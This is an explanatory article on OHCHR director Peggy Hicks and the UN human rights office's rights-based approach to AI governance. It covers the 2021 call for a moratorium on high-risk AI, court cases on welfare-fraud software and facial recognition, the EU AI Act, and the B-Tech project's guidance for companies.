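# Peggy Hicks on a human-rights-based approach to AI governance at the UN

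## Who Peggy Hicks is and why Hicks starts from existing human rights law

Peggy Hicks is a human rights lawyer and a director at the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), the UN body in Geneva that monitors human rights and advises governments on them. Hicks speaks for the office on digital technology and argues that governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through the human rights law they have already accepted. Under this human-rights-based approach, regulators judge an AI system by how it affects people's rights under international law, and they rely on the duties that states already have and the responsibilities that companies already have. The main alternatives are voluntary ethics principles and a new international agreement on AI.

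Hicks came to the subject from field work, teaching and advocacy. According to *Peggy Hicks*, a profile on the OECD's AI policy site, Hicks ran the Office of Returns and Communities in the UN mission in Kosovo and served as Deputy High Representative for Human Rights in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Hicks was also director of programs at the International Human Rights Law Group and a clinical professor at the University of Minnesota Law School. After serving as global advocacy director at Human Rights Watch from 2005 to 2015, Hicks moved to OHCHR in January 2016 to direct the division that handles thematic work and supports the UN's independent human rights experts. Hicks still held that post in the summer of 2026. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) listed Hicks as the division's director in its programme for 26 June. According to *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, an automatic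 transcript from UN Transcripts, Hicks opened a session of the UN's AI governance dialogue on 7 July as director of the division, now under a shorter name.

### What the UN human rights office can do

OHCHR works mostly through reports, advice and meetings. Much of this work starts with a request from the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states. In one resolution on digital technologies, the Council asked the office to convene experts on how technology companies should apply UN business standards and then report back, according to OHCHR's subsequent report. The office also monitors abuses, observes trials and advises governments on law reform. High Commissioner Volker Türk said in June 2026 that the office had carried out more than 5,000 monitoring missions in 2025 and influenced nearly 140 legal and policy reforms, according to UN Transcripts' automatic transcript, *Launch of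 the UN Human Rights Report 2025* (2026). Türk acknowledged that attribution is a problem and claimed influence over the reforms rather than sole credit.

The office cannot bind a state, order a company to withdraw a product or fine anyone. OHCHR can call for a ban on some use of AI, but only a government or parliament can enact one. The office has also shrunk. Türk said at the same event that it had ended some 300 staff contracts, about 15% of its workforce, and had run less than half as many monitoring missions as in 2024.

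This partly explains why Hicks argues from existing law. An official who cannot impose rules has a stronger case when governments have already promised to follow them.

### The law Hicks relies on

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Because the Declaration is not a treaty, states wrote its contents into two treaties, both adopted in 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as privacy, free expression, peaceful assembly and fair trial. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health, education and social security. A state that ratifies a covenant must respect the rights in it, protect people from others who would violate them, and take steps to put them into practice.

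A few rights, such as freedom from torture and slavery, are absolute, so governments may never limit them. Most of the rights that AI commonly affects can be limited, and lawyers test those limits in a fixed order. The lawyer Kate Jones explains this method in her 2023 Chatham House paper, *AI Governance and Human Rights*, using the covenant's article on peaceful assembly.

If police pointed face recognition cameras at a protest march, a court or UN committee reviewing the practice would first ask whether it interferes with a right. It does if the cameras record who attended or frighten people into staying at home. The interference violates the right unless it meets four conditions. A law must permit it, in terms clear enough for people to know when the law applies. The police must have a legitimate aim, such as public safety, rather than keeping a list of the government's critics. They must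 also show that the cameras are necessary because something less intrusive, such as more officers on the street, would not do. Finally, the gain must be proportionate to the harm, including the harm to the many marchers whom nobody suspects of anything.

Jones infers that human rights law does not prohibit face recognition as such. A constrained system, used for good safety reasons, could comply. This bears on the moratorium OHCHR called for in 2021, because suspending a technology until it meets certain conditions makes sense only if some uses could meet them.

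The covenants bind states, but companies build most AI systems. For companies, Hicks relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. Under their three pillars, states must protect people from abuse by companies, companies must respect human rights wherever they operate, and people whose rights a company has harmed must be able to get a remedy, for instance through a court or a complaints process.

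The Guiding Principles are not a treaty either. Their main practical tool is human rights due diligence, a continuing process in which an organisation identifies the actual and possible harm it does to people's rights, acts to prevent or address it, tracks whether the action worked, and tells the public what it has done. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants would check before release whether the software marks down women or disabled people, and correct or withdraw it if so. It would test again once employers were using it, and publish the results. This differs from ordinary risk management because the company is looking for dangers to the applicants rather than to itself.

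Nathalie Stadelmann, who works on B-Tech, OHCHR's project on technology companies, described this process at a workshop of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting open to governments, companies and civil society. According to the captions in IGF's *WS #362 Incorporating human rights in AI Risk Management* (2025), Stadelmann said that companies should deal with the most severe harms first, judging severity by a harm's scale, its scope and whether anyone can put it right.

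### The case against starting afresh

Ethics principles were popular in AI governance when the argument for human rights took shape. OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize "ethics" over human rights?* lists Google, Microsoft and IBM among the companies that had published such principles. A European Commission expert group also built its guidelines on four ethical principles, though it based those principles on fundamental rights. Compliance with these documents was voluntary. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, Gray recounts that critics came to suspect companies of "ethics-washing", or publishing principles for the sake of their reputations, and that some organisations responded by drawing up frameworks based on human rights.

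Hicks made the case for human rights at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025. According to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *New Technologies and the Impact on Human Rights* (2025), Hicks said that the conversation had changed over the previous year or so, and that people now had to explain why human rights were relevant to technology at all. Hicks answered that all UN member states have agreed to the human rights framework, so it remains "a touchstone that we can all agree on" even in a polarised world. Hicks added that the framework helps people decide what they want AI for, such as better health care or education. And because lawyers have worked with conflicts between rights for decades, it offers a way to handle them in which no right simply trumps another.

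Hicks had already made the first of these points at the 2023 forum, describing human rights as a universal agreement that could guide decisions on the internet and AI, according to the machine-generated summary in Digital Watch's *Upholding Human Rights in the Digital Age* (2023). Hicks also argued there that the framework keeps particular regions or industries from dominating the discussion.

There is good evidence that governments already accept the general principle. In its July 2023 resolution *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, the UN Human Rights Council affirmed that the same rights apply online as offline. On 6 October 2026 it adopted, without a vote, its first resolution on AI and human rights, as the law professor Yuval Shany reports in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*.

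According to Jones's Chatham House paper, every state is party to some of the core human rights treaties, but not every state has joined all of them. The United States has never ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and China has never ratified the one on civil and political rights. Companies in these two countries build most of the leading AI models. Hicks is right that both governments have endorsed the Universal Declaration's principles, but neither has accepted the full set of binding treaty duties.

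AI ethics also has wide agreement. Julian Theseira of the Centre for AI and Digital Policy pointed out on the same 2025 panel that 194 member states of UNESCO have adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI, so human rights have only a small advantage in the number of states committed to them. The more important difference is in what happens when someone breaks a commitment, and the evidence on enforcement below suggests that the record there is mixed.

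Others want a new agreement. *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* (Kriebitz and Corrigan, 2025) argues for a comprehensive framework under international law. Jones doubts that governments could negotiate new global norms in the current geopolitical climate. She points to the 1940s, when people widely supported human rights but disagreed about their content, and agreement took worldwide consultation and much political compromise. She sees no evidence that a universal code of AI ethics would be easier to agree on. OHCHR reached a related conclusion when it mapped the UN's work on digital technology. It found that gaps in protection came from poor implementation rather than missing obligations, according to the Geneva Centre's (2024) summary of the Council's debate on the study.

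That is a reason to put effort into existing duties first, but new rules may still be needed. The Council of Europe, for example, opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024 that builds on existing human rights. Global Partners Digital similarly argues in *What would a human rights-based approach to AI governance look like?* (2023) that governments should reaffirm existing rights, clarify how they apply to AI, and add tailored requirements only where current protection falls short.

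Hicks also made a more commercial argument in 2025, that respecting human rights helps innovation rather than hindering it. Jones gives some reasons to believe this. Common minimum standards stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones, and a company that considers rights early may avoid lawsuits later. These reasons are plausible, but neither Hicks's talk nor Jones's chapter measures the effect.

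Anita Gurumurthy, who heads IT for Change, criticised the idea from the opposite direction at the same session. She said that the present balance between innovation and rights creates "a human rights free zone for business", because governments set minimum thresholds when they should impose positive obligations. She argued that social harms are part of how companies innovate and that small adjustments will not remove them.

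### Whether rights are precise enough

Even supporters admit that a right to privacy or equality is much less specific than an engineering requirement. Global Partners Digital concedes that human rights obligations are often broadly worded and hard to apply to new technologies, especially when the AI system is opaque. Lane finds in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* that newer AI initiatives have made the law somewhat more certain, but that it still badly needs clarification. The gaps are worst for the responsibilities of private businesses and for rights other than privacy and data protection.

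Jones replies that the charge of vagueness is largely unfounded. Courts and UN bodies have decided many cases on how to weigh competing interests, and they adapt their methods when technology changes. For example, the European Court of Human Rights developed new tests for the bulk interception of online communications. She adds that ethics comes in many versions, and companies can choose between them.

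This answer is good for judges and for the government lawyers who must defend a policy before them, but it helps engineers less. The proportionality test does not specify how many false matches a face recognition system may produce, or which statistical definition of fairness a developer should use. Jhalak Mrignayani Kakkar, of the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, raised the same difficulty at the 2025 workshop on AI risk management. According to the IGF captions, she asked at what threshold a company should have to reduce a risk. She also said that a very broad list of risks makes it hard to develop specific tests, while a narrow one misses harms.

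Caitlin Kraft-Buchman of Women at the Table told the workshop that no international body had yet issued a standard human rights impact assessment. Her organisation was building a benchmark that developers could use to check a model against human rights criteria. Such tools may narrow the gap, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough.

The philosopher Cansu Canca (2019) made a more basic objection in *Why Ethics Cannot be Replaced by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*. She called replacing ethics with the Declaration a shortcut that does not solve the problem. Jones would partly agree, since her paper treats ethics and human rights as complementary. The defensible version of Hicks's position is therefore that human rights set the minimum, and ethical reasoning is still needed for choices the law leaves open.

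In June 2026, OHCHR tried to give governments more of the missing detail by publishing a study of states' obligations across the whole life of an AI system. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the study examined the duties that apply when AI is designed, developed, sold or used, including when a government buys it. Hicks was the listed speaker when the study came before the Human Rights Council.

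### Duties, remedies and weak enforcement

Human rights law has a clear advantage over ethics when a government uses AI. The state owes the duty, and in many countries a person can take the state to court. According to Chatham House's paper, courts do not grant remedies for breaches of ethics, but human rights claims have already led to prominent rulings on image databases and face recognition.

Human rights law is much weaker against companies. In a white paper for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Shany writes that hopes of holding technology companies accountable for violations "remain largely unmet", and counts B-Tech among the UN initiatives that have not yet changed this. Stadelmann said at the 2025 workshop that more companies were publishing statements on human rights, but that they still disclosed little about how they carry out due diligence. This worried OHCHR most in areas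 such as surveillance, migration and border control.

In South Korea, few organisations had adopted an optional impact assessment tool from the National Human Rights Commission, mainly because no law obliged them to. Byungil Oh of the digital rights group Jinbonet, named in Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025), told the workshop about the tool. He had helped develop it and had taken part in a trial on one of the Commission's own pilot systems, and he found it useful. South Korea's new AI law calls only for an effort to carry out such assessments, although Korean civil society groups wanted to make them mandatory for high-risk systems.

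Kakkar partly defended the soft approach, arguing that a company may look harder for problems if it knows that finding one will not automatically bring a penalty. That could be true of firms that already want to behave well, but the soft approach gives other firms no reason to improve and does nothing for people who have been harmed. Under the Guiding Principles, states should regulate companies. Hicks also said in a 2025 talk that rights-respecting technology requires oversight and accountability, along with transparency and participation, so by Hicks's own standards due diligence needs to be backed by national law.

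### Harms to society as a whole

At the end of the 2025 workshop, Richard Ringfield of BSR, a sustainable business organisation, asked whether an approach built on individual rights can capture AI's largest effects, such as changes to education and the loss of jobs. The panel had little time to answer. A speaker from the telecoms company Telenor agreed that human rights were not enough on their own. Kakkar said that people were reinterpreting rights for groups and communities, with ideas such as group privacy, and that social media had shown the need to assess effects on society as well.

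Hicks can partly answer this, because human rights law has always covered more than individual liberties. When Allison Gillwald, co-moderator of the other 2025 session, called for a shift towards economic and environmental rights, Hicks pointed out that economic and social rights "were there at the creation" and have a covenant as old as the one on civil and political rights. Hicks then called inequality and discrimination the greatest challenge in this field. Developers train systems on biased data. Investors fund what sells, which may not be what people most need. The poorest people are likely to get the benefits last, and a few countries hold most of the data centres and computing power.

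The covenant on economic and social rights gives a government duties towards its own people on some of these points, such as health and schooling, but it fits others poorly. A worker who loses a job to automation is harmed, usually without anyone having violated a right. The covenant also commits states to international cooperation only in general terms, so a country without data centres has no claim on a country that has them.

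Jones resists replacing individual privacy with a collective right. She thinks that the ban on discrimination, together with fair procedures, can protect people whom an AI system sorts into groups, and that discarding decades of case law would be rash. She leaves room for groups to enforce rights together. Some governments would go further. At the UN dialogue in July 2026, Morocco's minister Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni said that existing rights seemed insufficient for a technology spreading so fast. According to the automatic transcript from UN Transcripts, the minister gave the example of the psychological manipulation of children, which is hard to measure or even notice. The minister wanted governments to defend "cognitive rights", an idea that Chile had taken up some years before.

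CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* reports that OHCHR's June 2026 study also recognises that AI can create systemic risks. Due diligence can identify such risks before there is an individual victim to complain, so it covers more than a lawsuit does. It doesn't settle how much unemployment or dependence on foreign computing power a society should accept. Jones calls human rights necessary but not sufficient for AI governance, and wants governments to treat them as a baseline to which they can add new rights or ethical rules.

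## The 2021 call for a moratorium on high-risk AI

On 15 September 2021, OHCHR published a report asking governments to ban some AI systems and suspend others, its best-known demand about AI. Hicks and Tim Engelhardt, a human rights officer at OHCHR, presented the report to journalists in Geneva, according to UN Geneva's *OHCHR Hybrid press conference* (2021). The report went out in the name of Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, so the recommendations that Hicks explained and defended are formally Bachelet's.

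The Human Rights Council had asked for the report in a resolution that Cocito and De Hert, in *United Nations*, date to 26 September 2019. The Council wanted experts to discuss how AI could affect privacy without proper safeguards, and OHCHR to report back. To prepare *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), OHCHR held a two-day online seminar, invited written submissions, and drew on court rulings and academic research. It ran no experiments. The report's examples are good evidence that AI systems violate people's rights, but it does not estimate how often this happens.

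### The harms OHCHR found

OHCHR looked at policing and borders, public services, employment and online information. Police forces use AI to predict where crimes will happen and who might commit them, often from old arrest records. Officers make more arrests in neighbourhoods they patrol more heavily, so software trained on those records tends to send them back there. OHCHR concluded that a prediction alone should not give police grounds to suspect someone. It also criticised software meant to read emotions from faces, because researchers have found only a weak link between expressions and feelings. An officer who trusted it during an interrogation might mistake a suspect's nervousness for lying.

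Officials use AI to decide who is entitled to welfare and which families childcare services should visit. The officials may combine government records with information from data brokers, and the companies that run these systems can gain access to records on much of the population.

Employers use similar tools to hire, monitor and dismiss people. If a company has favoured white, middle-aged men, hiring software trained on its records would mark down equally qualified women and people of colour. Workers may accept intrusive monitoring because they need the job, so their consent offers little protection.

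OHCHR was concerned about social media companies that use AI to rank posts and profile their users. Recommendation systems had suggested survivors of violence and their abusers to each other as friends. The two people did know each other, so the software may have been accurate in these cases, and better predictions would not have prevented the harm.

### Ban, moratorium and regulation

OHCHR proposed different responses depending on whether safeguards could make an AI system lawful. It asked governments to indefinitely ban applications that cannot be used in compliance with human rights law. Examples included social scoring by governments, in which officials rate people on their behaviour, and software that sorts people into groups on grounds that discrimination law prohibits, such as ethnicity.

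OHCHR proposed a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that carry a high risk to human rights, to last until governments have adequate safeguards in place. It also asked for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces until authorities can show that they comply with privacy and data protection standards and that the system has no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination.

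Authorities would also have to meet five conditions that OHCHR (2020) had set out in a report on protests. They must carry out human rights due diligence before and while using the technology, and ask their suppliers to do the same. They need independent oversight and strict data protection laws. They must also consult the public and disclose who supplied the technology and how accurate it is.

OHCHR wanted governments to regulate other AI systems in proportion to their risk, starting with areas such as policing, welfare, employment and health care. Under this approach, a spam filter might need no special rules, while software that flags benefit claimants for investigation would need audits and a human who can overrule it.

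The wording is inconsistent about when the moratorium should end. The formal recommendations require "adequate safeguards", but an earlier paragraph would keep risky technology suspended until its use "cannot violate human rights". No government could guarantee that about a camera or a database, so the stricter wording would make the moratorium permanent. The formal recommendations are a better guide to what OHCHR wanted because they set conditions a government could meet.

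### The Dutch welfare-fraud case

SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, shows how the lawful-interference test works in practice. It let national and local authorities combine records they had previously kept apart, including data on employment, housing, education, benefits and health insurance. It flagged people whom officials might want to investigate. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped it for violating the right to privacy.

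The system clearly interfered with privacy, because officials combined detailed records about people they had no particular reason to suspect. It had a basis in Dutch legislation, but the court did not decide whether that legislation was clear enough. The judges accepted that preventing welfare fraud is a legitimate aim.

The system failed the tests of necessity and proportionality. The government had not disclosed how the software calculated risk, so neither residents nor judges could check whether it was reliable or whether the intrusion was justified. OHCHR added that officials had aimed the system at low-income and minority neighbourhoods, and that this led to discrimination in practice.

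The court did not forbid the government from using software to look for fraud. A narrower system that used fewer records and outsiders could inspect might pass the test. The case supports OHCHR's argument for safeguards before use, because the Dutch authorities had already analysed people's data by the time the court intervened.

### Facial recognition in public spaces

OHCHR's proposed moratorium on biometrics covers only remote recognition in public spaces. A remote system compares everyone who walks past a camera with a database, usually without their knowledge, whereas a phone's face unlock compares a cooperating owner with one stored template. The office was worried that governments could follow people through a city, which would discourage people from attending a meeting or a protest.

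OHCHR started with a narrower demand in its 2020 report on protests, which told governments never to use facial recognition to identify peaceful protesters, and to suspend its use at peaceful assemblies until they met the conditions above. At the launch, a journalist asked whether the pause also applied to places such as subways. Hicks replied that the same standards applied everywhere but that the office had not officially called for a wider moratorium, according to the automatic transcript in UNOG Newsroom's *OHCHR report press conference 25 June 2020* (2020). The office made that call fifteen months later.

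*Citing human rights risks, UN calls for ban on certain AI tech* (Thorbecke, 2021) describes two 2019 studies that had already found errors in facial recognition. In a US government study, most of the software tested produced more false matches for Asian and Black faces than for white ones. A British study found that 81% of the suspects flagged by the London police's system were innocent.

The British figure of 81% is the share of the software's alerts that were wrong, not the share of passers-by it misidentified. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 people, ten of whom are on a police watch list. If the software recognises all ten but wrongly matches 0.5% of the others, it produces ten correct alerts and about 50 false ones. About 83% of its alerts are wrong, although the supplier could truthfully advertise 99.5% accuracy. OHCHR did not specify which of these measures authorities should use to show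 that a system is accurate.

Authorities may also be unable to get the information they need. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal in England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not properly considered whether the technology might discriminate. The manufacturer had withheld technical details, citing commercial confidentiality, according to Computer Weekly's *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies*. The judges held that this did not excuse the police from their duty. Under OHCHR's proposal, a force in that position would have to wait before using the technology.

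### How Hicks defended the proposal

"This is not about not having AI," Hicks told journalists at the 2021 launch, adding that anyone using AI in areas critical to human rights had to do it properly and that no framework yet ensured this. The remarks appear in a longer version of an Associated Press story by Jamey Keaten and Matt O'Brien. UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021) also quotes Hicks as saying of the dangers that "it's not about the risks in future, but the reality today". Engelhardt called the situation "dire" and said it had worsened over the years.

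Hicks cited several court cases from the United States and Australia in which people had wrongly applied AI as evidence that it was already causing harm. Such cases support a moratorium on particular systems more strongly than one on all high-risk AI. A wrongful arrest is a good reason to stop the police from using the same software in the same way, but a weaker reason to stop the use of a medical system with a different purpose and different errors.

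The report named no country as an offender. Its main authors told the Associated Press that naming offenders was outside their mandate and might be counterproductive. Asked about China, Hicks said that the office was concerned there, as elsewhere, about transparency and about applications that discriminate against particular communities. By then the Washington Post had reported that the Chinese company Huawei had tested software to alert police when a camera detected a Uyghur, according to The Nation Thailand's *U.N. pushed for moratorium on uses of artificial intelligence* (2021). OHCHR wanted governments to ban software that singles people out by ethnicity, so a named example would have made the recommendation harder to ignore.

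Some news outlets reported the proposal as much broader than it was. Michigan Public's *The U.N. Warns That AI Can Pose A Threat To Human Rights* (2021) described a moratorium on AI systems in general, and the opening sentence of the UN News report also left out the limit to high-risk systems. Wyrich's *UN calls for immediate halt to use of facial recognition* included the limit in the article but not in the headline. Even AI for Good's *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR)*, a page on a UN website, calls the suspension of remote biometric systems a ban.

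OHCHR's press release, reprinted in Scoop's *Artificial Intelligence Risks To Privacy Demand Urgent Action* (2021), limited the moratorium to systems that pose a serious risk to human rights. Keaten and O'Brien's *UN urges moratorium on use of AI threatening human rights* correctly reported that Bachelet had not called for an outright ban on facial recognition. UN member states had asked for the report but had not agreed to its recommendations, which were the High Commissioner's.

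### Spyware and the 2022 report

The launch came two months after journalists and Amnesty International revealed how governments were using Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Someone who installs Pegasus on a phone can read its messages and listen through its microphone. According to UN News, the company's spyware had affected thousands of people in 45 countries. In August 2021 several UN special rapporteurs, independent experts who do not speak for OHCHR, called for a global moratorium on the sale and transfer of such surveillance technology.

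Spyware does not need AI, but it raises the same problem of governments buying a powerful tool before they have laws to control it. In its 2020 report, OHCHR had already supported a pause on export licences for surveillance technology. The pause would last until technical limits restricted the products to lawful uses, or until exporters could ensure that the products went only to countries where an independent judge must approve each use.

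OHCHR's next privacy report, published in September 2022, covered spyware, encryption and the monitoring of public spaces. The office asked governments to suspend the sale and use of hacking tools until adequate safeguards were in place. Even then, it said, police should hack a device only as a last resort, to deal with a specific serious crime or a serious threat to national security.

The office also defended strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. These positions conflict somewhat, because police who cannot intercept messages have more reason to hack phones. OHCHR addressed this by accepting hacking in a few individual cases and opposing measures that weaken encryption for everyone.

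In July 2025, Hicks told a session on AI standards that some surveillance technology should stay off the market until standards exist. It would be easier to check whether standards exist than whether there are "adequate safeguards". But a standard can specify how accurate a camera system must be without settling whether a city should use it.

### Objections to a temporary pause

Many campaigners wanted a permanent ban on facial recognition for surveillance. Hicks acknowledged in 2020 that Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, were calling for one. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future told Thorbecke that the technology, like nuclear or biological weapons, was too dangerous for governments to regulate effectively. Greer still supported OHCHR's proposed moratorium as an immediate step.

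OHCHR's own account of the harm offers a good argument for the campaigners' position. Several of its conditions for ending the pause concern accuracy and bias, which better software could fix. But a more accurate system is better at tracking people, so it could frighten more of them away from a protest. OHCHR can reply that any use after the pause would still have to be necessary and proportionate, and that independent bodies would supervise it. These safeguards protect people only where those bodies can overrule the police, and governments that abuse surveillance are unlikely to allow that.

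A permanent ban also has a drawback, because police could not use the technology to find a kidnapped child, even if a judge approved and the system searched for nobody else. Whether a ban is justified despite this depends largely on how much one trusts governments to keep to such narrow uses.

OHCHR did not define "high risk", so a company trying to comply could not tell from the report whether it had to stop selling a product. OHCHR listed areas that regulators should tackle first, but risks vary greatly within each area. In health care, for example, a hospital's system for deciding who gets treatment can harm a patient far more than its appointment software can.

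Enforcement is also a problem, because each government would judge whether its own safeguards were adequate. The authorities that want to use a system would have to supply the evidence that it is safe. The required oversight bodies could check that evidence, but a government would first have to create and fund them.

### What governments did

Some governments acted before OHCHR's report. In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, passed a broad ban on facial recognition that covered the local police. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed bans on social scoring and some real-time facial recognition, and OHCHR cited this proposal with approval. The report therefore did not prompt the proposed European bans, but it supported people who wanted stricter ones. These included the EU's own data protection authorities, according to Weiss (2021), in *UN Human Rights Office Urges Governments to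 Cease Use of AI Systems*.

ICNL, a non-profit law organisation, points out that UNESCO's November 2021 recommendation on AI ethics rejects social scoring and mass surveillance, but the recommendation is not binding. Italy went further a month later and suspended facial recognition cameras in public places until the end of 2023, then extended the suspension to the end of 2025. This was a moratorium, but it had a fixed end date, whereas OHCHR had wanted the end to depend on conditions being met. It also made exceptions for police and courts.

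The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to the bans OHCHR proposed. Its original prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Use of AI | OHCHR's position in 2021 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Ban on scoring by governments | Ban for governments and companies when the score leads to unjustified or unrelated harmful treatment |
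| Sorting people on discriminatory grounds | Ban | Ban on using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation, with some exceptions |
| Remote facial recognition in public | Moratorium until authorities meet the conditions | Ban on real-time use by police, with exceptions |
| Emotion recognition | Warning about use by public authorities, such as in police stops | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |

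The exceptions for real-time facial recognition are substantial. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing these uses. Police then need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use, although in an emergency they can start without it and request it within 24 hours.

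These rules resemble the lawful-interference test, since they require a legal basis, a specific aim and a limited search. They are stricter than OHCHR's moratorium in one respect, because the ban on general real-time scanning by police will remain even if the software improves. They are weaker in other respects. Police may run facial recognition on recorded footage under separate rules, although this can also reveal who attended a protest. The ban on emotion recognition does not cover police interrogations, one of OHCHR's main examples.

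The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for national security. It does not stop European companies from exporting systems that they may not sell at home, although OHCHR had asked governments to prevent harm outside their territory as well. The sale of surveillance software by a European company to a repressive government therefore remains largely a matter for export controls.

Britain, which is outside the EU, has expanded police use of live facial recognition. South Wales Police resumed using it after changing its procedures, and in August 2025 the British government announced ten more vans with the technology for seven police forces.

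## Companies and technical standards, 2019 to 2025

Most AI systems would fall outside the bans and moratoriums that OHCHR proposed. Companies decide how to build and sell these systems, often following technical standards that engineers have agreed on in committees, so OHCHR has tried to bring human rights into both company decisions and standard-setting. It started B-Tech, its project for technology companies, in 2019, two years before the moratorium report, and published a report on technical standards in 2023.

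### How B-Tech works

OHCHR outlined a draft plan for B-Tech at a meeting in Tunis in June 2019 and then invited written comments. Respondents stressed the role of governments and wanted the office to look beyond the largest companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Key takeaways from written submissions received from the open consultation*.

Hicks presented the finished plan that November at the Internet Governance Forum in Berlin. According to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Business and Human Rights in Technology Project* (2019), she said that companies were committed to the UN Guiding Principles but found them hard to apply to products such as facial recognition. Technology companies lacked the years of earlier cases that clothing and mining companies could draw on. When an audience member called human rights documents products of an analogue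 world, Hicks replied that dignity, privacy and non-discrimination are not analogue ideas, although applying them online takes new work.

Mark Hodge, a consultant to the project, explained its four areas of work:

- **Business models.** A company that earns its money from personal data has a reason to keep collecting it. Hodge said that such basic decisions can cause harm that is hard to reduce later, in day-to-day operations. B-Tech would examine these risks without labelling any business model good or bad.
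- **Due diligence and end use.** A company that sells facial recognition to a police force may not know how officers use it, and its contract may give it little influence over them.
- **Accountability and remedy.** Several companies may contribute to the same harm. Sometimes the government that should provide a remedy has caused the harm itself.
- **Regulation and incentives.** Governments can pass laws, but they can also influence companies through trade policy and through what they buy.

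B-Tech brings companies together to work through difficult cases, and OHCHR uses the discussions to write guidance. Hicks said that companies often learn most from one another and that the project could give them a safe space to do so. The office asked each participating company for a small financial contribution as a sign of commitment. Switzerland had also contributed, and Hicks said that OHCHR would not let companies fund the whole project.

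This arrangement gives OHCHR access to information it has no power to demand. A company can take part in B-Tech and then ignore the advice, and outsiders may not find out because companies discuss their problems in private. A nominal payment is also weak evidence that a large company is committed, since it may value its association with the UN for other reasons.

In Berlin, Hicks acknowledged that companies sometimes have strong incentives to do the wrong thing and that the UN works too slowly for the technology sector. Hicks wanted B-Tech to publish practical guidance quickly, even if that exposed the office to more criticism.

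### Matching generative AI to human rights

Generative AI produces text, images and other content. B-Tech presented a set of papers on it at a summit on 30 November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *UN B-Tech Generative AI Summit* (2023). The papers cover companies that supply data and other resources, develop AI systems, or use them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*.

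One of the documents is a taxonomy that lists ways generative AI could harm each of ten existing human rights, according to Lazzaro (2024) in *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers*.

Article 12 of the Universal Declaration protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, including personal information that people never agreed to share for this purpose. A chatbot might later repeat someone's home address to a stranger.

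Article 7 entitles everyone to equal protection against discrimination. A model can pick up stereotypes from its training data and repeat them, for instance by producing only pictures of men when a user asks for a surgeon. It may also work much worse in some languages than in others, so some people get poorer answers about their health or legal rights.

Article 18 protects freedom of thought. A company could use what it knows about someone's fears to generate messages that manipulate that person's political views or purchases. This differs from an ordinary privacy violation because the harm is what the company does to the person's thinking, even if it obtained the data lawfully.

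The taxonomy helps a company notice harms that a list of technical faults would miss, such as a chatbot giving out someone's correct address. But a list of rights does not show how likely or serious each harm is, so a company has to investigate its own product. In *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, an interview published by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), an OHCHR official points out that AI's effects depend on the tool, the sector and the state of the rule of law in a country.

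### What each company would have to do

If a health insurer wants to use a chatbot built on another company's model to answer customers' questions, both companies have to deal with the risk to privacy, but they control different parts of the system.

The developer would start by checking what personal information its training data contains. Testers would try to make the model reveal that information, and the developer would consult people for whom a leak could be especially dangerous, such as those hiding from a violent former partner. It could then remove private records from the data, retrain the model and delay the release if the model still revealed addresses in tests. After release it would repeat the tests with every update, give people a way to report leaks, and publish the results.

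These steps would not protect the insurer's own records. If the insurer connected the chatbot to its customer database, a flaw in that connection could show one customer another's diagnosis. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* notes that one company's decisions can affect others along the chain. In this example, the insurer could create a risk that the developer had no chance to test for.

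*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, sets out what companies like the insurer should do. The Working Group is a panel of independent experts that reports to the Human Rights Council and does not speak for OHCHR. The report covers governments and companies that buy or use AI but do not develop it. It draws on more than 75 written submissions, as well as interviews and consultations.

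Following the Working Group's approach, the insurer would first list all the AI systems it uses and work out whom each could harm. It would consult customers, including those with stigmatized conditions, and give the chatbot access only to the records it needs. It would also require the developer to document how the model works. The Working Group thinks such transparency should take precedence over trade secrets, especially where the risk to human rights is high.

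A single insurer may be too small a customer to get the documents. The Working Group therefore suggests that companies act together, since many buy from the same few developers. If the developer still refused, the insurer could buy a different system or keep its human staff. Once the chatbot was running, the insurer would track complaints, tell customers they were talking to a machine, and let them ask a person to review a decision.

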